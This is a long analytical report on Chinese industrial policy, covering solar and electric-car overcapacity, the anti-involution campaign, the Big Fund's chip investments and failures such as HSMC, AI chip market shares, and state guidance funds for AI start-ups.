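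Exports can also end the price war, since foreign orders for 400 units would fill all ten plants. Without those orders, the plants with the lowest costs have the advantage. A plant that reduces its running cost to 40 still earns 10 on each unit when the price is 50, and it can cut its price further than its rivals can. Years of such competition tend to leave a few very efficient firms.

### Solar's two gluts

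China's first solar glut began with easy credit. ChinaFile's *Shedding Light on the Solar Crisis* (2012) describes how banks, under orders from Beijing to support new energy, lent freely to new manufacturers, while local governments also supported them for the sake of jobs and growth. By 2012 Zhejiang province alone had more than 200 solar manufacturers, most of them less than five years old. The large Chinese companies exported about 90% of their output.

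Foreign demand then shrank. European governments cut their solar subsidies during the euro crisis of 2011, and the United States imposed anti-dumping duties in 2012. The price of polysilicon fell from $500 a kilogram in 2008 to between $20 and $30 by mid-2012. Ten large foreign-listed Chinese solar companies lost $612 million in the first quarter of 2012.

One of them was LDK Solar, the most important company in the city of Xinyu. That summer the city government agreed to repay about ¥500 million of LDK's debt from its own budget. LDK collapsed the following year anyway, as did its larger rival Suntech, and hundreds of smaller companies stopped production.

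Beijing rescued the rest of the industry mainly by finding it more customers. It set ambitious targets for installing solar panels in China and agreed on prices with the European Union. The state also paid solar farms for their electricity on terms guaranteed for 20 years. This made banks willing to lend to them, according to Dang (2026) in an opinion article for the state-run Global Times, *How China achieved its photovoltaic turnaround*. The surviving manufacturers were fewer and stronger, and went on to dominate the world market.

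The second glut followed Xi's 2020 pledge to cut China's carbon emissions. Local governments again offered land, tax breaks and finance, and even companies with no background in solar accepted. Caixin Global's *China’s Solar Industry Enters Painful Reset* (2026) describes a toy maker that built a solar business in Wuzhou. When the venture failed, the city ordered the company to return ¥510 million in incentives and pay a penalty of ¥51 million. Another city, Yangzhou, wants ¥147 million back from a maker of seamless garments.

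By 2024 the world had enough factories to make more than twice as many solar panels as it installed. Panel prices halved in 2023 and fell by another quarter in 2024. Caixin Global (2025) reported that polysilicon plants' output fell from 98% of capacity to less than 40%. The five largest solar companies cut their workforce by more than 30% in 2024, and more than 40 smaller ones went bankrupt, sold themselves or left the industry.

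The losses have continued, with listed solar companies losing an estimated ¥50 billion or more in 2025. *国资委定调 "坚决合并精简" ，光伏底部并购整合有望提速* (Wei, 2026) reports that 19 of the 22 main manufacturers lost money in the first nine months of 2026, with combined losses of ¥31.4 billion. It also reports that new solar installations worldwide were falling for the first time in almost 20 years, so the second glut lacks the growth in demand that ended the first.

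Low Chinese prices have also closed factories abroad. Norwegian Crystals, a supplier of silicon ingots, went bankrupt in 2023, and the Swiss panel maker Meyer Burger followed in 2025. According to CSIS, panels from European, Indian and American manufacturers often cost 50 to 100% more than imports. The United States more than tripled its capacity to assemble panels between 2023 and early 2025, but it still imports most of the cells that go into them.

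The pattern extends beyond solar. Rhodium Group estimates that China's surplus in manufactured goods has roughly doubled since 2019, to about $2 trillion a year. Dollar figures miss much of the change because Chinese prices have fallen. For many products, China's market share has grown about twice as fast by volume as by value. Other countries, not only rich ones, usually respond with trade barriers. *Chinese industrial policy, trade and the global order* (Magnus, 2025) lists Brazil, Mexico and Turkey among the countries that have acted to protect their manufacturers.

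### Electric cars: 400 closures and still a price war

According to widely repeated press counts, the number of registered electric car ventures in China fell from about 500 in 2019 to about 100 in 2023. Many of the 400 that disappeared had never built cars in large numbers, so their exit removed little capacity. In the ten-plant example, closing the same share of plants would have removed enough capacity to end the price war. The number of companies in an industry can therefore be a poor guide to how much it can produce.

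The price war began in earnest in January 2023, when Tesla cut its Chinese prices for the second time in three months and many competitors followed. The market was growing very quickly at the time, but even a growing market can end up with overcapacity if every company builds for the market share it hopes to win, because those shares can easily add up to more than the whole market.

BYD gained the most. It began as a battery maker and still produces its own batteries and many other parts, so it can make cars more cheaply than most rivals. Its sales grew from about 0.4 million vehicles in 2020 to about 4.3 million in 2024. In May 2025 it cut the prices of 22 models by up to 34%, and that year it passed Tesla as the world's largest seller of battery-only cars. But the price war hurt even BYD, whose profit in the second quarter of 2025 was about 30% lower than a year earlier.

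State support doesn't fully explain BYD's success, because its rivals could get support too. Magnus counts BYD and the battery maker CATL among the few companies that prospered even as the state withdrew help from producers.

Cities have rescued carmakers as well as solar companies. In 2020 investors led by the city of Hefei put ¥7 billion into Nio, an electric car company that had nearly run out of cash. Nio had a popular product and went on to expand, though it kept losing money for years. The solar company that Xinyu rescued soon collapsed. Both rescues kept capacity in a crowded industry, which hurts competitors, but a city has little reason to consider that harm because most of those competitors are elsewhere.

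The shakeout in cars is incomplete. Sorensen writes in *China Says It Has Too Much Competition* that China has dozens of electric vehicle brands. In July 2026, Huang reported that investors were watching electric vehicles and energy storage for signs of the problems seen in solar.

### Why the steel and coal cuts worked

Beijing has closed surplus capacity before. pv magazine's *Why China is struggling to consolidate its PV industry* (2026) cites coal and steel from about 2015, along with cement, glass and aluminium. In early 2016 the State Council set out to close 100 to 150 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity within five years and about 500 million tonnes of coal capacity in three to five years. It also set aside ¥100 billion to help workers who lost their jobs. Officials reported reaching the upper steel target about two years early.

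China's factory-gate prices soon began to recover, rising in September 2016 after falling for more than four years. The closures were only part of the reason, because a property boom was also raising demand for steel. Some of the closed steel plants had already been idle, and China produced much more steel in 2020 than before the cuts began.

State ownership made it easier to close coal and steel plants. State-owned companies ran much of both industries, so Beijing could order their managers to shut plants and press state banks to deal with the debts. Most solar companies are private. Their technology also changes much faster, which makes closure quotas harder to set. According to CSIS, the newest mass-market type of solar cell went from 8% to 70% of the market in three years. Companies have to keep building new production lines even during a glut, or they will be left with obsolete ones.

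### The anti-involution campaign

The present campaign began in July 2024, when the Party's Politburo warned companies against involution. It became more forceful a year later, when Xi chaired a meeting on disorderly price cutting and regulators drafted changes to the Price Law that would make it easier to punish sales below cost. Officials also pressed carmakers to end their price war and pay suppliers faster.

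Solar is the campaign's hardest test, and the polysilicon price is a convenient measure of the campaign's progress. The figures up to 2024 come from CSIS, the next two from Caixin Global, and the last from Wei.

| Date | Price per tonne | Stage of the price war |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | ¥230,000 | New factories are about to outrun demand |
| End of 2023 | ¥65,000 | The price war has begun |
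| End of 2024 | About ¥39,000 | 33 solar manufacturers agree to coordinate capacity cuts |
| Second half of 2025 | ¥50,000 to ¥60,000 | Large producers plan to buy out weak ones |
| Late July 2026 | ¥30,000 to ¥32,000 | Regulators have blocked the buyout |
| Early December 2026 | About ¥32,000 (futures) | Producers have made new pledges, and regulators have issued cost rules |

The recovery in 2025 depended on a proposal by the largest polysilicon producers to form a joint company that would buy about a third of the industry's capacity and close it. Hopes for the campaign raised polysilicon futures by 80% in a month, according to Caixin Global's *The Peril of Excess Solar Power Capacity* (2025). The joint company opened in December with ¥3 billion in capital, but the buyout would cost tens of billions. In January 2026 the antitrust regulator halted the plan and told producers to stop coordinating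 their output and prices. By then the industry had cut less than 10% of its capacity.

The regulator's concern was reasonable, because if six of the ten plants survive and can agree on a price, nothing prevents them from raising it above 90. But each owner wants someone else to close, so without coordination the surplus capacity disappears only through bankruptcies, takeovers or government orders, which are all slow where cities protect local firms.

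Regulators and producers have since focused on prices. In August 2026 eight leading polysilicon producers pledged not to sell below a cost benchmark, according to Zhang (2026) in *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*. There were no new transactions the following week, according to Willis (2026) in *China's polysilicon market halts as industry enters wait-and-see phase for price rebalancing*. In October the eight companies met again to discuss below-cost sales and output cuts.

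In September 2026 the state planning agency and the market regulator told manufacturers how to calculate the costs used to judge whether a price is illegally low. Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026) explains that regulators should normally use the company's own cost of making the product. If they cannot calculate that, they may use the industry average and allow a margin below it.

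If all ten plants in the example obey a common minimum price of 90, each still loses 1,600, because the rule does not bring in more orders. The smaller loss helps weak plants last longer. A minimum based on each company's own costs instead lets efficient producers undercut inefficient ones and drive them out, which would eventually remove capacity. But regulators would need reliable cost figures for every company and product, and each company has a reason to understate its costs.

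New limits on energy use may do more, because they apply to the plants themselves. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) reports that mandatory standards will take effect in January 2027 and should help push inefficient producers out of the market. The government has also told the large state-owned companies it directly controls to merge or shrink divisions with overcapacity, and to avoid takeovers that only rescue failing firms. This resembles the method that worked in steel and coal, but private companies dominate solar, so it reaches only part of the industry.

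By late 2026 the campaign had not restored solar's profits. At the end of October, producers held about 587,000 tonnes of unsold polysilicon, enough to meet more than six months of demand. But several leading companies lost less in the third quarter than in the second, and Wei cites forecasts that more weak producers could leave the industry in early 2027 as their loans come due.

Conditions across manufacturing are somewhat better. Factory-gate prices rose 0.4% in August 2026 after falling 0.7% in July, though the statistics bureau partly attributed the rise to stronger demand from industrial upgrading. An official at the planning agency told Xinhua that the campaign was showing results but that irrational competition remained prominent in some industries.

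Other policies are working against the campaign. Rhodium Group finds that Beijing still supports industries with severe overcapacity and encourages them to upgrade their technology and win market share instead of cutting capacity. Upgrades may lower a factory's costs, but they can also increase the amount it can produce.

### How long does relief last?

Xie argues that any such campaign will bring only brief relief because local officials' incentives stay the same. A crackdown can only suppress overcapacity temporarily or move it to another industry. China already has more than 60 makers of humanoid robots and 30 rocket companies, and Chinese commentators are warning of gluts in newer industries too.

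The history of individual industries is more encouraging, and suggests that closures can bring years of relief, particularly when demand is growing. About ten years passed between Suntech's collapse and the start of the current solar price war. Shipbuilding also shed many surplus yards after 2009. Steel and coal prices recovered after 2016, although Xie still lists steel among the industries with chronic involution.

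Xie's explanation holds up better than the prediction that relief is always brief. Solar's recovery ended after Beijing announced a new goal and local governments again offered land, tax breaks and finance. The 2013 closures had removed many weak companies but did not change what mayors gain from attracting new ones.

Tighter local budgets, which DiPippo and colleagues describe, and Beijing's planned list of banned subsidies may now limit what mayors can offer. Demands for repayment in Wuzhou and Yangzhou suggest that some cities are already less patient with failed ventures, but two cases are too few to establish a trend.

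Chinese economists disagree about the underlying cause. Huang Yiping of Peking University blames investment binges by local governments in an interview with The East is Read (*Huang Yiping*). Li argues in *Anti-Involution, Overcapacity and China's Domestic Demand Problem* that weak domestic spending is a deeper problem than excess production. Sorensen also emphasises the shortage of customers.

In the ten-plant example, 400 extra orders would help as much as four closures. Stronger demand is a plausible remedy for cars, which households buy. It is much less plausible for solar, because China is on course to make five to eight times as many panels as it is likely to need. Stronger demand would also leave local incentives unchanged, so cities could respond by subsidising still more factories.

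Chinese state media often reject the claim that these sectors have overcapacity. China Daily's *'Overcapacity' claim masks anxiety over China's green edge* (2026) attributes Western complaints to worry about China's growing strength in clean energy and advanced manufacturing. That worry is real, but it cannot explain Chinese companies' losses.

Beijing also has reasons to tolerate those losses. By Xie's figures, China makes 76% of the world's lithium-ion batteries and more than 60% of its electric vehicles, despite chronic price wars in both industries. Companies that survive such competition have learned to expand quickly and operate on very thin margins, which makes them formidable competitors abroad. Xie concludes that Beijing has little incentive to change the system beyond occasionally curbing its excesses.

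## What did China's chip funds waste, and what did they build?

China's solar companies built far more than they could sell, while its chipmakers built too little for a country that already bought more chips than any other, most of them foreign. The state responded mainly by buying shares in chip companies. Between 2014 and 2024 it raised ¥687 billion for one central fund, usually called the Big Fund. Local governments also backed many chip projects, some of which failed without making a chip. The Big Fund's money went mostly into factories, including those that now make AI processors for Huawei.

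### How a guidance fund works

The Big Fund is a government guidance fund, which uses public money to attract other investors. Suppose a city sets aside ¥1 billion to support chip companies. It appoints an investment firm as manager, which must raise another ¥2 billion to ¥3 billion elsewhere. The manager then buys shares in promising companies. When one of them lists on a stock exchange or attracts a buyer, the fund sells its shares and divides the proceeds among its investors. The state loses its money if the company fails, but unlike with a grant or an ordinary loan, it shares in the profit if the company succeeds.

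Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes how national funds invest in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds that private firms usually run. Each layer of funding adds conditions. Cities often require a company to invest part of the money locally. Officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. More than 80% of Chinese venture deals contain a redemption clause, which requires the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as going public by a set date. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable.

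Such a clause leaves an investor with much less risk than an ordinary shareholder and the founder with more. Wang concludes that investors whose money was meant to stay in for 15 to 20 years can end up demanding returns within three to five. That is very little time for a chip factory, which takes years to build and longer to run well.

### Why most funds missed their targets

Yifan Wei, Yuen Yuen Ang and Nan Jia found that in 2021 only 26% of guidance funds had reached their target size and about a third had made any investment. Those figures count funds, and the shortfall in money was smaller. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that 1,741 funds had raised ¥4.76 trillion by early 2020, or 43% of their combined ¥11 trillion target. Figures that Wang cites for the end of 2024 work out at 62%, excluding infrastructure partnerships but including money that investors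 had promised and not yet paid.

Many funds were still looking for investors in 2021, so some may have been slow to raise money rather than defunct. But the creation of new funds had peaked around 2016, so most had already had several years to find investors.

CSIS summarises the three researchers' explanation as a lack of good private partners and companies, turnover among local leaders, and the difficulty of judging a fund's results. The best venture capital firms can raise money without accepting the government's conditions, so the funds tend to attract weaker managers, who struggle to raise the rest of the money. Poorer provinces make this harder by contributing as little as a tenth of the target themselves, and they have fewer companies worth backing.

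Guiyang, the capital of the inland province of Guizhou, had several of these problems. In 2016 it launched a big data fund that was supposed to attract ¥100 billion to ¥150 billion for companies in the industry. The provincial leader behind the strategy moved to another post in July 2017. The researchers could find no investment by the fund up to 2021. New leaders gain little from finishing a predecessor's project and often prefer to announce their own.

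When a young company collapses, an auditor also can't easily tell whether the fund manager was corrupt, careless or unlucky, so a cautious official may prefer not to invest at all. State Council guidelines issued in January 2025 tried to address this. According to KrASIA's *How will China's government investment funds evolve under new guidelines?*, officials are to judge funds over a longer period and allow for some losses, and governments are to stop creating funds just to lure companies to their area.

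Overall, CSET judged the funds less harshly than the 2021 numbers suggest. It found many funds badly planned and the model often inefficient, but also saw many advantages over China's older policy tools.

### Who pays for the Big Fund?

The Big Fund has had no trouble raising money. Its first phase collected ¥138.7 billion from 2014, against a target of ¥120 billion. The second raised ¥204 billion in 2019 and the third ¥344 billion in 2024.

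Most of this money comes from the state. The finance ministry has a 17% stake in the third phase, worth ¥60 billion, and the investment arm of China Development Bank, a state lender, has 10.5%, according to The Star's *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024). Six large state-owned banks planned to put in another ¥114 billion, a third of the total (China Daily, 2024). The fund has 19 shareholders (TechNode, 2024), including investment firms linked to local governments (Fortune, 2024).

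Sino IC Capital, a management company, chose the investments for the first two phases. More than 67% of the money went to foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs, according to the South China Morning Post. These included the largest, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) in Shanghai. A single advanced foundry costs billions of dollars, so the Big Fund made much larger and more concentrated investments than an ordinary venture fund would.

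The fund's first phase is now old enough to collect returns on its investments. Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) reported a series of share sales early in the year, including up to 2% of Anlogic, a chip designer that expected to lose at least ¥230 million in 2025, and up to 3% of a Shanghai company that the fund had helped to found.

China Policy's *The Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* interprets the sales as a sign that a decade of subsidies is ending. That seems too strong, because an 11-year-old investment fund has to sell at some point, and the fund's third phase is larger than the first two combined. Investors expect the third phase to concentrate on materials, equipment and other technologies for which China still depends on foreign suppliers.

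### The foundry that never made a chip

The most notorious failure was a district government's project, not the Big Fund's. In November 2017, the Wuhan district of Dongxihu and a newly registered Beijing company founded Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC). The Chinese outlet 36Kr investigated the project, and Gan's *Out of bargaining chips* and Boyd's *Billion Dollar Heist* report its findings in English.

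The Beijing company promised ¥1.8 billion for 90% of the shares but never paid. Wuhan's Dongxihu district paid ¥200 million for the other 10% and had added about ¥8 billion by March 2019. Dongxihu invested partly because it wanted a promising chip company like Yangtze Memory, which was in another Wuhan district.

The man who started HSMC used a false name and posed as a vice president of Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading chipmaker. He had only a primary school education. But HSMC hired Chiang Shang-Yi, a former head of research at TSMC, whose contacts helped it buy an advanced lithography machine, the tool that prints circuits onto silicon. The factory's ceiling was too low for the machine, so builders had to raise it. In January 2020, a month after a ceremony to welcome the machine, HSMC mortgaged it for ¥580 million.

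By the end of 2019, HSMC had received ¥15.3 billion. 36Kr estimated that ¥12.4 billion should have remained after building costs and wages. In July 2020, when the district announced that the project could not continue, little more than ¥10 million was left. Some of the missing money had gone to companies with ties to HSMC's managers, but most of it is still unexplained. CSIS gives the investment as $18.97 billion, but that was roughly the project's planned size. HSMC actually received about $2.4 billion, about a ninth the size of the Big Fund's first phase.

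HSMC was the worst case in a wider rush. More than 58,000 semiconductor-related companies registered in the first ten months of 2020, according to a state media count that CSIS cites. That October, the state planning agency warned local officials that they would be held responsible if chip projects they supported failed.

### Unigroup's debts and the corruption cases

Tsinghua Unigroup, a conglomerate part-owned by Tsinghua University, failed mainly because of debt. Its assets grew from ¥1.3 billion in 2009 to ¥297.8 billion in 2019, according to *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence* (Qin, 2025). Its chairman, Zhao Weiguo, bought chip and computer companies with borrowed money, and much of the debt came due long before the purchases could pay for themselves. The university began to withdraw its support in 2018. Unigroup could not issue new bonds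 after March 2019, and it defaulted in November 2020. A few months earlier, it owed ¥202.9 billion, according to Caixin (2021).

Tsinghua Unigroup's lenders lost surprisingly little. The financial site BondbloX estimated that creditors would recover 95 to 100% of what they were owed, partly in shares. An appraisal valued the company's assets at ¥121.5 billion against debts of ¥137.6 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Tsinghua Unigroup Defends Restructuring Plan*. Two investment firms led a takeover that brought in ¥60 billion, according to Caixin's *Bankrupt Unigroup Gets $9.4 Billion to Advance Restructuring* (2022). The shareholders, Tsinghua University and Zhao's own company, gave up their entire stakes.

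In May 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence, which in China usually becomes life imprisonment. It found that he had helped an associate take property worth more than ¥470 million, and that his other dealings had cost the state more than ¥890 million and a listed company ¥46 million. These sums total about ¥1.4 billion, less than 1% of what Unigroup owed in 2020, so theft does not explain its collapse.

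Zhao ran Unigroup, not the Big Fund, but the fund's own managers began to come under investigation in July 2022. They included Ding Wenwu, the fund's former president, and Lu Jun, who had run Sino IC Capital. The Party later expelled Lu over bribery. CSIS says a court found Ding guilty, but China Policy describes both men as still awaiting trial in early 2026, and no verdict for either seems to be public. The amount of money involved is also unclear.

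Fraud, bad bets and ordinary failures need different remedies. A basic check of the founders' careers might have stopped HSMC. Unigroup needed lenders who would refuse to finance long projects with short loans. But some failures are a normal part of risky investment. A fund that puts ¥100 million into each of ten companies still makes a profit of ¥300 million if six fail completely, three return the money and one grows tenfold.

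The number of failed chip companies is therefore a poor measure of waste. The return on everything a fund bought would be a better one. For the Big Fund, Wei, Ang and Jia report only that by 2019 the first phase had invested ¥31.3 billion in 19 listed companies and recorded a return of 125%. Companies that reach the stock market are usually the successes, so the return on the whole portfolio could be much lower.

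### What the money built

Yangtze Memory (YMTC), the chip funds' best result, began as a subsidiary of Unigroup, the conglomerate that also produced one of the worst. It started with Big Fund money and survived Unigroup's bankruptcy. YMTC makes flash memory, which stores data in phones and computers. Manufacturers fit more data on a chip by stacking more layers of memory cells. YMTC's chips had 64 layers in 2019 and 232 by late 2022, about level with those of the leading South Korean and American producers.

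ChangXin Memory (CXMT), which the city of Hefei backed from the start, began producing DRAM, a computer's working memory, in 2019. Until then South Korean and American companies had supplied almost all the DRAM China used.

SMIC's progress is the most important for AI. The newest lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which can print very fine patterns in one exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Netherlands has never let it sell one to China. SMIC uses older machines, whose light has a longer wavelength, and exposes the same layer several times with different patterns. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with a processor that SMIC had made this way, with what the industry calls a 7-nanometre process. TSMC reached that stage in 2018, also without extreme ultraviolet light, and by the end of 2025 it was making 2-nanometre chips.

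Wang lists two makers of chipmaking equipment, NAURA and Piotech, among the companies the first phase supported. CSIS cites Bloomberg research that finds China growing stronger in packaging and testing, the last stages of production. China's share of the chip design market rose from 2% in 2014 to 8% in 2023, but that was short of its goals and mostly in simpler products.

Chinese AI chips have gained market share much faster. Chinese companies supplied about 41% of the AI accelerator cards that went to Chinese customers in 2025, or 1.65 million of about 4 million, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Nvidia supplied 55%.

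The next table gives IDC's figures for the first half of 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 and TechNode reported them that October.

| Supplier | Share of shipments | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% (678,000 chips) | Public shareholders, United States |
| Huawei | 28% (572,000 chips) | Its employees |
| T-Head | 7% | Alibaba |
| Cambricon | 5% | Public shareholders, Shanghai |
| Kunlunxin | 4% | Baidu |
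| Hygon | 3% | Public shareholders, Shanghai |
| Others | 19% | Smaller Chinese makers and other foreign suppliers |

The five named Chinese suppliers together have 47%. The Chinese total could be from 47% to 66%, depending on how much of the last row is Chinese. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) puts it above half.

This change came partly from Nvidia selling less. Its shipments fell by 44%, or about 530,000 chips, from the first half of 2025. Huawei's shipments rose by at most 270,000, which replaced only about half of the chips Nvidia no longer sold.

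Nvidia has also lost less market share than some analysts expected. The investment bank Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share would fall to around 8% in 2026, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. Bernstein's estimate for 2025 was lower than IDC's, so the two may measure the market differently.

### How far behind are the chips?

Measuring share by the number of chips overstates China's position because Chinese chips are less powerful. Huawei's September 2025 road map listed its Ascend 950, due in 2026, at 1 petaflop (a thousand trillion calculations a second) at a precision common in AI work. Nvidia's B200, which was already on sale, manages about 4.5 petaflops. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking hundreds of chips into one system, but the system uses far more electricity for the same work.

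Making more chips is difficult too. Each extra exposure at SMIC adds cost and another chance of a defect. Defects lower the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a wafer has room for 60 large AI chips, an 80% yield gives 48 good chips and a 40% yield gives 24. The wafer costs the same to process either way, so each good chip costs twice as much at the lower yield.

DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end AI accelerators in 2026, well over twice as many as in 2025. That would be only about 13% of the world total. Low yield is one of the constraints on shipments. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that sit next to the processor. The United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024, and CXMT has been trying to develop a domestic version.

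### Did the funds cause the progress?

In *National Industrial Investment Fund and Enterprise Value*, Luo, Song and Xie compared how companies' value changed after the Big Fund invested with the change at companies it had not yet entered or never did. They found that the investment raised a company's value by making finance easier to get and improving market confidence. But the fund may have picked companies that were about to do well anyway. Investors may also pay more for a company because the state backs it, whether or not its chips get better.

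International comparisons suggest that money was not the main constraint. Pinelopi Goldberg and four other economists, whose work CSIS reviews, studied chip policy across the main producing countries from 2010 to 2022. China spent the most, though not an unusual amount for the size of its economy. (The OECD found that Chinese chip companies received more support relative to their revenue than foreign ones.) Yet China progressed more slowly than other countries had, and Goldberg and colleagues point to its limited access to foreign technology as an explanation. Other countries had built their industries with technology obtained through foreign investment, joint research and licences. China struggled to negotiate such deals before 2010, and export controls later blocked much of the access it still had.

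Others argue the opposite, that the controls made the funds work. A new chipmaker needs customers who will put up with its early faults, and Chinese companies had little reason to do that while they could buy the best foreign chips. Huawei used TSMC until American rules cut it off in 2020, which gave SMIC a customer with excellent engineers and no better option. Beijing has also pushed government agencies and companies to buy domestic chips, and TrendForce reports that Chinese suppliers are to provide at least 80% of the core technology in a planned national programme of data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has complained that the controls hand Huawei a $50 billion market, though he has an interest in selling there.

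The timing supports this argument for AI chips. When the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the Big Fund had been investing for eight years, and Nvidia still dominated the Chinese market. But factories take years to build, so some of the later gains may have come from the earlier spending.

Memory chips are a problem for the argument. YMTC made 64-layer chips and developed its 232-layer chip while its customers could still buy from Samsung or Micron. In late 2022, American restrictions cut it off from equipment it needed to expand. Controls therefore seem to have helped Chinese companies find customers while making it harder for them to improve their products.

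The two explanations are also compatible, because the state paid for much of the factory capacity and the controls brought it customers. The companies that design the AI chips relied less on the Big Fund, since Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu could pay for their design teams out of other businesses. But without SMIC's factories, Huawei would have had almost nowhere to make its chips after 2020.

It is less certain how much of the demand for Chinese chips would outlast the controls. Chinese customers still took 678,000 Nvidia chips in the first half of 2026, despite limited supply and official pressure to buy Chinese. Li finds that Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models.

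## Does the state fund and steer AI as it did earlier sectors?

China's chip factories relied on state money from the start. But DeepSeek, the country's best-known AI lab, was almost three years old and already famous abroad when a national fund bought shares in it in June 2026. That fund supplied only about 2% of what the lab raised. The state does now provide most of the new money in Chinese venture capital, and in 2025 it created two national funds that invest in AI. The state therefore has far more influence over AI start-ups in general than over the few that train frontier models.

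### How the state came to dominate venture capital

In a venture capital fund, limited partners put up the money and a general partner chooses the companies to invest in. Most of the money was foreign when China's first internet companies were young. Foreign capital fell from 91% of what Chinese venture and private equity funds raised in 2006 to 2% in 2025, according to Kwan's *China's VC/PE Market Transformed by the Rise of State-owned Capital*.

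Beijing and Washington both helped drive foreign investors away. Wang describes how Beijing's 2021 crackdown on technology companies and an American dispute over auditing standards closed off New York listings, which had been the main way for foreign investors to cash out. In August 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies. By the time the restrictions took effect in January 2025, many foreign firms had shrunk, split off or closed their Chinese operations. Private Chinese investors could not fill the gap, partly because financial rules from 2018 had restricted their largest source of money.

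By 2024 venture fundraising had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade, and state-owned investors supplied 82% of new contributions from limited partners. That percentage overstates the growth in state investment, because the state's share also rises when other investors pull back. If the state put in ¥60 billion a year and other investors cut their contributions from ¥60 billion to ¥13 billion, the state's share would rise from 50% to 82% without any extra spending. State funding did grow soon afterwards. TMTPost's *China's Private Equity Market Sees Strategic Shift* puts government commitments in the first quarter of 2025 at ¥418.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, though the Big Fund's third phase inflated the total.

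SCCEI's *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?* summarises a study in which Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu asked fund managers to rate possible investors (limited partners). The average manager preferred investors without government ties, and the best-performing firms had the strongest preference.

The 82% also covers only money that goes into investment funds. It leaves out what technology companies spend on their own models, what founders invest of their own money and what companies raise on stock exchanges. Frontier labs get most of their money from these sources. Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told a congressional committee that Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years (Chan 2026). By comparison, the state's national AI fund has $8.2 billion.

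### One yuan, three tiers

The finance and industry ministries set up the ¥60 billion AI fund in January 2025, partly with money from the Big Fund's third phase. It backs young companies at every level of the industry, from computing power and data to robots and self-driving cars. Provinces that want a share of the national money usually have to commit some of their own, according to Gregory and Hammond's essay *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* in American Affairs.

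The second and larger fund, the national venture capital guidance fund, covers AI and several other technologies. *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (Ouyang, 2025) reports that the state planning agency and the finance ministry launched it in December 2025 with ¥100 billion at the national level. It will run for 20 years, ten for investing and ten for selling its investments, according to a Webull account of the official press conference. Webull is an investment platform.

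Money from this fund passes through three tiers before it reaches a company. The national fund invests in three regional funds, which cover the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta and also take money from local governments, state-owned enterprises and other investors. Wang gives the regional funds' registered sizes as ¥30 billion to ¥47 billion, while China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) gives more than ¥50 billion each. The regional funds then invest in smaller funds, usually under private managers, which make most of the equity investments in start-ups. Planners hope that each yuan from the central government will bring in about ten more from regional and private sources.

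To attract private money, state investors often agree to be paid last. Kwan explains that private partners first get back their investment plus an agreed return, and the state partners share whatever remains. Suppose a fund takes ¥50 million each from the state and private investors, and promises the private investors a ¥10 million return. If the fund recovers only ¥60 million, the private investors take all of it.

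On paper, this money can stay invested for 20 years, but it faces the same short deadlines as money from other guidance funds. City officials want a visible result before they change posts, so their funds come with local reinvestment rules, which require fund managers to invest some multiple of the city's contribution in local companies. A city that puts in ¥100 million might require ¥150 million of local investment. A start-up can satisfy the rule by opening an office or a production line there, even if it would have learned more by spending the money on research.

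The private manager's fund has to repay its own investors, and Chinese funds tend to run for fewer years than Western ones. Most managers protect themselves with redemption clauses. Suppose an investor pays ¥50 million for shares in a start-up that promises to list within four years or return the money with 8% simple interest. If the start-up misses the deadline, it owes ¥66 million, and it has probably already spent the original ¥50 million. Investors have begun to pursue founders' personal assets, and founders who cannot pay can end up on a national blacklist of debtors.

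Court guidance has made investors even less patient by giving them only six months to use a buyback right once a company misses its target. An investor who believes in the company might otherwise have waited another two years for the listing, but would now lose the right by waiting. Each investor also has a reason to demand payment before the others do and the money runs out, as in a bank run.

Wang's estimate that such pressures shrink the horizon to three to five years comes from contract terms and interviews with investors and start-up employees. Nobody has yet measured how long the state's AI investments last, and the venture fund is too new to provide evidence. Kwan independently describes the same local rules and buyback demands, and adds that managers of state money have a duty to preserve its value, so they tend to choose safer, more mature companies than the early-stage ones the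 policy is meant to help.

Beijing knows about some of these problems. Under trial rules from January 2026, government funds should invest early, in small companies and for the long term, and should prevent look-alike competition. Such rules can lengthen the period over which officials judge a fund, but they do not lengthen a mayor's time in a post or the life of a private manager's fund.

### What happened to AI companies with state backing

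*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of the state's AI investments, found more encouraging results than the funds' short horizons and cautious managers would suggest. It examined 1,863 government funds with $912 billion in capital by mid-2023. Almost three-quarters of the money went first into other funds, so the economists used shareholder records to trace it through up to four layers, linking more than 90% of it to companies that produce goods or services.

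They then searched 80 million business registrations for terms such as "machine learning", "big data" and "automation", and found about 1.4 million AI companies. Government funds had invested $184 billion in 9,623 of them. The study compares these 9,623 with companies backed by private funds and companies with no venture investors, measuring performance by how much software each company produced.

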